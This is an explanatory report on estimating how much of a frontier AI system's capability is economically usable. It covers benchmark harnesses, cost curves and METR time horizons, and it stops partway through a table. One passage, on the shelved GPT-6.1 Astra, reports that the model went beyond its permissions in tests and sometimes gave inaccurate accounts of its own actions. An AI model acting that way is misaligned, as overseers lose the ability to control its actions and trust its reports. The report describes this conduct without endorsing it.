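# Forecasting how much of a frontier AI system's capability is economically usable

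## What economically usable capability means

The economically usable capability of an AI system is the set of tasks it does reliably enough, to an acceptable standard, and at a lower total cost than the alternative. A frontier system (one of the most capable at a given date) can do much more than this in its best test run, and test scores mostly reflect that best performance. Forecasting how the system will change a business or an economy requires an estimate of its usable capability.

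A clerk prepares quotations for clients. She reads the client's email, looks up prices, applies the discount and the tax, and fills in the firm's template. If a language model given the same email and price list has produced a correct quotation once, the task is possible for it. If the model gets four quotations in five right, whether the firm can rely on it depends on which ones it gets wrong. If it fails only on quotations in foreign currencies, the firm can send those to the clerk and leave the rest to the model. If any quotation could be wrong, someone has to check them all. The success rate is 80% in both cases, so reliability here means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, rather than how often.

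A correct quotation can still be unacceptable, for instance because its wording commits the firm to terms that its lawyer would reject. The model is worth paying for only if its fees, plus the cost of checking its work and fixing its failures, come to less than the cost of the clerk's time. At a success rate of four in five, the total could be higher or lower. Even a model that meets all these conditions may go unused because nobody has connected it to the price list.

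A list of "possible" tasks is a lower bound on what a model can do, because it includes only what somebody has managed to get the model to do so far. Nobody observes latent capability, which is what a system could do with the best prompting, tools and budget anyone could give it. Evaluators see only the results of their own elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training they tried. The same model's score can change a lot with the software and budget used.

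### Benchmarks, agents and tokens

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built 226 benchmarks, each with 50 queries from one work activity or occupation. They had a second language model judge whether each answer was better or worse than a reference model's. A benchmark score measures performance on the tasks in that benchmark and does not by itself show how well a model would perform on other tasks.

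An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it a goal, carries out each action the model proposes, such as opening a file or running a search, and returns the result. This repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out. Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Developers usually charge by the token, so an agent that takes a hundred steps to prepare a quotation costs far more than a chatbot that answers once.

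### Five stages from laboratory to routine

Between a first success and everyday work there are five development stages:

1. In a laboratory test, the developer or an outside evaluator runs the system on tasks of their own choosing, and no customer depends on the result.
2. In a restricted release, selected organisations get access, often with some functions switched off.
3. In a general release, anyone who accepts the terms and pays the price can use the system.
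4. In a supervised pilot, an employer tries the system on real work while staff check what comes out.
5. In routine use, the work depends on the system, with no more checking than the firm has decided to keep up permanently.

The stage pass rate is the share of what passed one stage that also passes the next. If a firm pilots ten tasks and three become routine, the pass rate for the last stage is 30%. The stages can happen out of numbered order, since a firm with restricted access can run a pilot before the general release.

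Each stage also provides different evidence. A laboratory test can show that a system can do a task and, if repeated enough times, something about how reliably it does so. Only the people who would have to sign or receive the work can judge whether it is acceptable. Usually only a pilot shows how much time staff spend checking the work.

### The usable share as a chain

The usable share is usable capability divided by a stated total. It breaks down into four factors:

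usable share = (share possible) × (share reliable, given possible) × (share acceptable, given reliable) × (share economic, given acceptable)

Here is an invented office with 100 distinct tasks.

| Test | Tasks that pass | As a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | |
| Possible | 60 | 60% |
| Reliable | 40 | 67% |
| Acceptable | 30 | 75% |
| Economic | 20 | 67% |

The usable share is 20%. The office uses the model for eight of the twenty usable tasks, which is 8% of all its tasks and 40% of the usable ones. So 60%, 20%, 8% and 40% are all true of the same office and model, and any of them could appear in a headline.

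Published frameworks tend to have fewer links than the chain above. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) multiplies the share of tasks that AI could technically automate by the fraction of those that firms do automate, which rises over time along an S-shaped curve. That fraction combines the effects of verification, liability and integration overhead. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) is closer to the chain. It has a language model score each occupational task twice, first for the percentage AI could complete to a professional standard with no cost, legal or organisational barriers, and then for the lower percentage that the median employer could realistically get. Those scores are the model's judgement and were not tested in trials. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes almost directly from the first link to the last. Its measure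 of "observed exposure", from *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), identifies tasks that language models could in theory speed up and that also show automated use at work.

Separating usable capability into more factors helps because different events change different factors. A price cut changes the economic factor but not reliability, and a new licensing rule changes what is acceptable. A forecaster who tracks only a single fraction for usable capability can see it rise without knowing which factor changed, and so can't tell whether the rise will continue.

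The economic factor should include the work of checking AI output, which can be substantial. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts not only working time but also the period in which an error stays undetected while somebody remains liable for it. For a venture capital partner, that period lasts years, so verification can be prohibitively expensive even when the output is quick to read.

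In the same paper's model, firms then have an incentive to deploy agents without affordable oversight. This is a reason to keep use outside the chain. A firm can leave a profitable task alone, and it can also use a model where the result is unusable under the definition above. In a real office, the eight tasks might not all be among the twenty.

### Why the factors must be conditional

Each factor has to be a share of only the tasks that passed the earlier tests. Multiplying shares of the whole list (60% × 40% × 30% × 20%) gives 1.4%, which is too low because the calculation removes the same failed tasks more than once.

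A less obvious mistake is to use a factor measured on a different set of tasks. Suppose the model would cost less than the staff on 50 of the 100 tasks if quality did not matter. Using 50% as the last factor gives 15 usable tasks, but the true figure is 20. In this office the cheap tasks are mostly the easy ones, so tasks the model does well enough are more likely than average to be cheaper with the model. In an office where the acceptable tasks were the expensive ones, the same method would give too high a figure.

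The direction of the condition matters as well, and Wan and colleagues' data give a clean example. They had a language model play a worker doing each task with a chatbot's help and estimate the time saved. Of the 2,017 tasks with appreciable Claude use, 1,478 were ones where the estimated saving reached at least a quarter of the time, or 73%. But 7,159 tasks had a saving that large, and the same 1,478 are only 21% of those. The other 79% had little or no Claude use. Anyone who swapped the two percentages would be wrong by a factor of more than three. (The 79% probably overstates how much potential lies idle, since work that people do with other companies' products is invisible in Claude's records. The savings are simulated, too, and for chatbots only.)

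Success rates in usage data also depend on which tasks customers choose to bring. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when customers reached it through their own software. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded. On a fixed set of tasks from the research organisation METR, the corresponding length for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in Anthropic's sample, was about two hours. The settings differ in several ways, but one clear difference is that METR assigns the tasks, while customers bring the ones they expect to work. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the customers' success rate by a "possible" share taken over all tasks.

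### Tasks, hours or wages

The invented office had a usable share of 20% by count of tasks. If its 100 tasks take 1,000 hours a month in total and the 20 usable ones take four hours a month each, the usable share is 8% of hours. If the clerks who do those 20 tasks are paid $25 an hour and the office pays an average of $40 an hour, the usable share is 5% of wages.

In the full report behind the January edition, Anthropic calculates "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. It weights Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of working time. Only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks appear in Claude's usage, yet the occupation has some of the highest effective coverage because one of the two, reading documents and entering what they contain, takes up most of the day. Half of a microbiologist's tasks appear, but the hands-on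 laboratory work that fills their time does not. Effective coverage still falls short of measuring the economically usable share because it doesn't include cost.

Weighting by pay can shrink a figure dramatically. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They added up the pay for every task that a vision system could do more cheaply than the firm's own staff and divided it by the pay for all tasks. Exposure, in this literature, means that an AI system could in principle do or speed up a task. Their results for US businesses outside farming depend heavily on the denominator:

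| | Exposed to computer vision | Worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least one such task | 36% | 8% |
| Share of all pay | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for exposed tasks. Someone quoting the study can therefore choose 36%, 23% or 0.4%, depending on the point they want to make. Fixed costs are the main reason some exposed tasks aren't worth automating. In Svanberg and colleagues' example, a bakery with five bakers spends about $14,000 a year on visually checking ingredients, far less than a vision system would cost to build and maintain. These costs are for purpose-built systems and use figures from 2023 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a general-purpose model that the bakery could rent.

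An overlapping team has since changed the method. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11% of vision-exposed pay is worth automating firm by firm, and substantially more if all firms doing the same task could share one system. The earlier model considered only systems good enough to replace the worker on a task, whereas the later one lets a firm choose a cheaper, less accurate system and keep people for the rest, so the change from 23% to 11% should not be read as a decline. Most of the saving Li and colleagues find comes from this partial automation, because getting from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy.

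That fits poorly with the chain, in which every task either passes or fails. When a model drafts the quotation and the clerk finishes it, hours saved is a safer unit than tasks.

The total number of tasks can also change. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* includes new tasks that AI creates, alongside the ones it automates or assists. If the invented office grew to 130 tasks with 24 of them usable, the model would do more useful work, but its usable share would fall from 20% to 18%.

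### The comparison with mineral reserves

Geology has a much older version of this problem. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and the US Bureau of Mines set out a common classification in 1976, and the appendixes to the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* still use the revised version. A resource is a concentration of material that is, or might become, economical to extract. A reserve is the part that is economical to extract at the time of the estimate. Ritchie and Roser (2024), in *What's the difference between mineral reserves and resources?*, say that to count as a reserve, a mineral must be known to exist with some confidence and be profitable to extract.

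Reserves change because price and technique change. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Although mines have produced about 712 million tons since then, reserves had grown to 980 million tons by 2024, three and a half times as much as in 1970.

Much of this carries over to AI. Usable capability also requires evidence that the system can do the task and a cost below that of the alternative. Any estimate needs a date, because a cheaper model or a better harness can quickly make an uneconomic task usable. USGS counts ore as a reserve even if no mine is operating, and similarly, twelve of the invented office's twenty usable tasks were usable although nobody was using the model for them. USGS also has a category of restricted reserves, which meet every requirement except that laws or regulations forbid extraction. A capability that would be profitable to use but that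 regulators bar firms from using is in much the same position.

The comparison with copper ore fails on depletion, because mining uses up the ore, while a model that has written a thousand price quotations for one firm can write them just as well for the next. The computing power to run the model can be scarce, but that affects only the cost of using it. Sampling is also less reliable for models. With enough evidence, geologists can assume that ore continues between drill holes, but a model that handles quotations in dollars may fail on those in euros.

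Latent capability differs from copper most in having no definite total. The Earth's crust contains a definite amount of copper, although that amount is poorly known; the 1970 estimate for all resources, discovered or not, was 1.6 billion tons. Latent capability depends on prompts and tools that people have yet to invent and on tasks that do not exist yet, so no survey could establish what percentage of it is usable. A usable share needs a countable denominator, such as a task list or a wage bill.

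## One model, several scores: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day, in two tests that differed only in the harness and its settings. A forecaster estimating what share of Astra's latent capability is usable would first have to decide which score, if either, measures that capability.

### Two harnesses on one benchmark

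The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes compared with a human player. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the benchmark gives Astra's score and the cost of the run at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

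| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness is deliberately plain and works the same way for every developer's model. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July, ARC Prize's official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped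 the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. In OpenAI's July test, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

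The two headline figures for Astra come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with reasoning switched off, Astra in the adapter still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, probably because a model that has lost track of a game keeps making moves that add to the cost without making progress.

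ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. The adapter score is the better guide to usable capability, since customers have access to those features. Measuring progress from one model to the next requires keeping the harness the same. The most widely shared comparison, which TNW admits to having published too, put Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but a good part of the apparent jump came from the change in harness.

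Neither harness shows the most Astra could do with tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and execute code, and there it built its own maze solvers and planners for the games. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well Astra could do paid work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The effect of spending is easier to see on a benchmark that Astra mostly fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

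Astra solved two of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none.

Even the score of two depends on Astra's token prices. OpenAI had not published them when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. At those rates, Astra solved three problems within the cost limit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs at Astra's own prices, which put the third solution over the limit at $405, and removed it from the score. If Astra's prices had been just over a quarter lower, the same run would have scored three.

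Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including the one that had cost $405. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Astra's success rate varied a lot across those five problems. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. Anyone who had stopped after one failed attempt at problem 548 would have concluded that Astra couldn't solve it. Astra also failed in all 172 attempts that Epoch AI ran across 56 of the remaining problems. This is decent evidence that it couldn't solve them at the budgets tested, but not that it couldn't solve them with larger ones.

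The test also requires proofs to be written in Lean, and a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalize it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the written proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Mathematicians grading proofs in English might have given Astra a higher score.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra's score remains 3% because Epoch AI counts only solutions from its official runs.

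### From internal use to general release

On 1 August, before customers could use Astra, OpenAI announced that an internal version had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed would have cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. That is about $200 a problem, whereas Epoch AI's attempts cost about $44,000 for each problem solved. The problems are different, so some of the gap may be real. But Epoch AI's figure includes every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announcements like OpenAI's as a numerator without a denominator, since AI companies have disclosed little about how many problems they tried.

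The public release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. For large companies, Astra was off by default until an administrator enabled it.

Some of the measured capability did not reach those customers. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. The released version helps review and patch code but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept attack. OpenAI's policy therefore makes most of what ExploitBench measures unavailable to ordinary customers at any price.

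OpenAI planned to loosen these restrictions for defenders over the following weeks through a programme called Daybreak. If it does, usable capability in cybersecurity will rise without any change to the model. OpenAI warns that its safety checks also sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, and that tasks developers run through the API (the interface for outside software) stop completely when this happens. Laboratory success rates may therefore be slightly too high even for permitted tasks.

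OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model went beyond what it had permission to do and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions progress on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and says OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. A more persistent agent would probably have scored higher on long tasks, but customers gained nothing from that improvement because the model failed on acceptability.

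After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, soon after ending a pause in training its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off the models' internet access before it resumed training. The new model was immediately available to paying ChatGPT users and through the API, where it cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If these results hold on real work, the lower cost matters more for usable capability than the higher score.

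### How the denominator moves

Each of these scores is a lower bound, as is the earlier list of "possible" tasks. A better prompt or harness, more attempts or a larger budget could raise the score. The same problem arises with GPT-5.6 Sol, which has three time horizons, and with freelance projects, where improved harnesses change the results.

The usable share can therefore fall while usable capability stays the same, if the share is measured against latent capability. Suppose a mathematics department will pay up to $300 for an attempt at an Erdős problem. After the benchmark run, Astra was known to be able to solve three of the problems, two of them within the department's budget, so the usable share was 67%. After the additional attempts, it was two out of five, or 40%. If Astra turned out to be able to solve all 17 problems now settled, given enough money, the share would be 12%. The department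 gets two solutions in all three cases, so its share of the full list of 68 problems stays at 3%.

Researchers noticed this well before Astra. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it produce many answers and choosing among them. The paper compared these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the model's score as much without the technique.

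Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. One small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Teaching a model to use such a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some techniques made the model much more expensive to run. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers to each maths problem multiplied the running cost by about 200.

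Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had limited confidence in any single figure. A gain of 5 on one benchmark also doesn't mean a model is as useful overall as it would be with five times the training, because many techniques help only with particular kinds of task. Still, they concluded that a safety assessment made at release should leave room for techniques invented later, and the same applies to economic forecasts.

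In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI tried to estimate the denominator directly. It pooled more than a hundred runs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, from several models and harnesses, including 32 runs of GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that even with many more runs, the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 70%. That ceiling may well have been right for the models of the time, but it did not hold for later ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra alone scored 97.6% on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

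### Choosing the best answer with hindsight

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious attempt to measure what single scores leave out. It ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and calculated how well someone could do by always making the best choice among them. The models, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year older than Astra.

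Sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would reduce the error rate by 54% on average, compared with using the best single model on each benchmark. This assumes that each model's chance of answering each question correctly is known. If every model instead answered every question ten times, and a free, error-free judge picked a correct answer whenever there was one, the error rate would fall by 82%.

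The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", makes the gain sound larger than it is. The 82% is a reduction in errors, averaged over the benchmarks. Average accuracy rises about 13 percentage points, from 82.4% to 95.2%, while the average cost per question rises 55-fold, from $0.17 to $9.34. That increase is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes the comparison as being at matched cost. The authors all list an affiliation with Martian, which sells software for routing questions between models, so they have an interest in the gap being large.

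Fowler and colleagues do take care to correct the 54% figure for one source of exaggeration. If several equally good models each answer a question ten times, one of them will come out ahead by luck, and always picking the winner makes the choice look better than it is. Without the correction, estimated accuracy would have been slightly too high and estimated cost much too high.

The larger problem is the perfect judge, which counts a question as solved if any of the 210 answers (ten from each of 21 models) is correct. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 88% of the time (1 − 0.99²¹⁰), even though a system with a 1% success rate is not competent at the task. Multiple choice makes this worse, because ten blind guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time. Evaluators normally pose the science questions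 in GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks, with four options, and its accuracy under the perfect judge is 100%.

Choosing the best attempt in hindsight is fair only if the user has a practical way to check the answers. The Erdős problems meet this condition because Lean can check whether a proof is valid at almost no cost, so a mathematician who pays for six attempts and gets one valid proof can identify it and use it. The same goes for any task with a reliable automatic test. The clerk preparing quotations has no such test. Given 210 versions of a quotation, she would have to find the correct one herself, which would take longer than writing it.

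Even where checking is easy, the result describes a collection of 21 models, not the latent capability of any one of them. It is a reasonable estimate of what that collection could achieve with ten attempts per model, provided that the cost of every attempt is included. The 54% figure is more relevant to usable capability than the 82%, but it is still an upper limit, because a real router has to guess which model will do best.

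### Reporting a curve

The practical remedy is to state the harness, the budget and the date with every score, and to show how success changes with spending. Adamczewski and Bloom give enough detail to do this for Astra on the 68 Erdős problems, with costs at Astra's September 2026 prices:

| Spending limit per attempt | Solved in the benchmark run (one attempt each) | Solved at least once in any attempt |
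|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 1 |
| $200 | 0 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 | 2 |
| $400 | 2 | 3 |
| $500 | 3 | 4 |
| $700 | not tested | 5 |

The right-hand column uses hindsight, since it counts the cheapest success on each problem and ignores the money spent on failures. Someone with one attempt per problem should expect a result closer to the middle column. Both columns are approximate, because a model that can see its remaining budget adjusts its pace. An agent told it had only $100 might have worked faster than these agents did over their first $100, or given up sooner.

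A forecaster can look up the score in the table at whatever budget a customer would accept, and look again when prices fall. Extrapolating to budgets beyond the table is riskier. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the returns to spending more on each task as an open question and says experiments show "logarithmic gains at best". On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, so if going from $100 to $1,000 adds five points, the next five cost another $9,000.

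The spending figure should also be the run's actual cost, because a higher effort setting doesn't always cost more. In the Standard harness, Astra's cheapest run got its best score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already connects each model's results at different reasoning levels and labels the harness for each result, so readers can see that 62.7% and 99.9% belong to different curves.

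## Task length at higher success rates: METR's time horizons

The Astra curves plot success against money, while the research organisation METR plots it against task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's best-known figures use a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work that nobody checks. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

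### From timed humans to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR updates the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time them, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them.

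METR then chooses a harness for the model, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original series. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

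p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^b. At t = h the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the value of t on the same curve where the odds are four to one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in this sense is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new fault.

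A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the clerk's quotations, the model's value to a firm depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which group a task belongs to.

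### The series and its uncertainty

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for the main models up to February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
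| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it includes values below GPT-5.2's estimate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

The noise comes from a shortage of long tasks. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) introduced the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even this larger suite "nearly saturated". METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

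Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). That change is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, but part of the difference between two models' horizons can still come from the fitting.

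Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the series starts. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. With the new suite, METR estimated 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a common compromise for recent models. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, four months by 8, and 89 days by 17, so forecasts that start from the same model can differ almost fivefold.

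METR's tracker isn't a complete record of the best models. It lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a time horizon. METR says it may skip releases because its capacity is limited, so a gap in the chart isn't evidence that progress has paused.

### What happens at 80% and 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to any other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Longer tasks then have lower success rates for the same reason that fewer radioactive atoms survive for longer periods, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The probability of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), which gives:

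horizon at success rate q = h × ln q / ln 0.5

At an 80% success rate, the multiplier is 0.32, so a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes should have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a third as long.

METR's logistic curve has a second parameter, the steepness, so it can pass through both values. For Opus 4.5 this requires b to be about 0.58. Here is what the two forms imply at higher success rates:

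| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 95% | 21 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

At a 99% success rate, the two predictions differ by a factor of nearly 40 because they treat short tasks differently. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of failing a short task is almost proportional to its length, so a task must be about ten times shorter for failure to be ten times less likely. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, the task must be about 50 times shorter, and the model still fails a noticeable share of tasks that a person would finish in a minute or two.

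Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts Gus Hamilton's finding that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task continues. Agents therefore do worse than Ord's model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter for how the risk changes over time. A Weibull curve through Opus 4.5's two values puts the 99% horizon at about 2.5 seconds, even lower than the logistic curve's estimate.

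GPT-5's results suggest that a falling failure rate may reflect the mix of tasks rather than an agent becoming more careful as it works. If a model can't do some tasks at all and does others every time, its attempts at the tasks it can't do fail early, and most of the attempts still going are on tasks it can do. The average risk then falls even if the risk within each task stays the same.

None of these 99% figures was measured. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also make the result unreliable. If the scoring software wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in fifty, even a perfect model would score only 98%. METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but a growth trend doesn't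 provide a starting value.

The shape of the curve at shorter lengths is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The reanalysis found that difficulty for AI barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

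This particularly affects the 80% horizon. If a model's success rate stays near 80% on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a slight improvement can move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is close to the upper end, so it is less precise than it looks.

### The gap as a lag

A forecaster can convert the gap between the two horizons into a delay. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every 89 days, the 80% horizon would reach 289 minutes in about 10 months. If they double every four months, it would take about 14. Counting from November 2025, the 80% horizon would reach 289 minutes between September 2026 and January 2027.

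The calculation assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate, in which case the ratio between them should stay the same from model to model. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected METR's earlier figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which allow a comparison:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Lag at 89-day doubling | Lag at four-month doubling |
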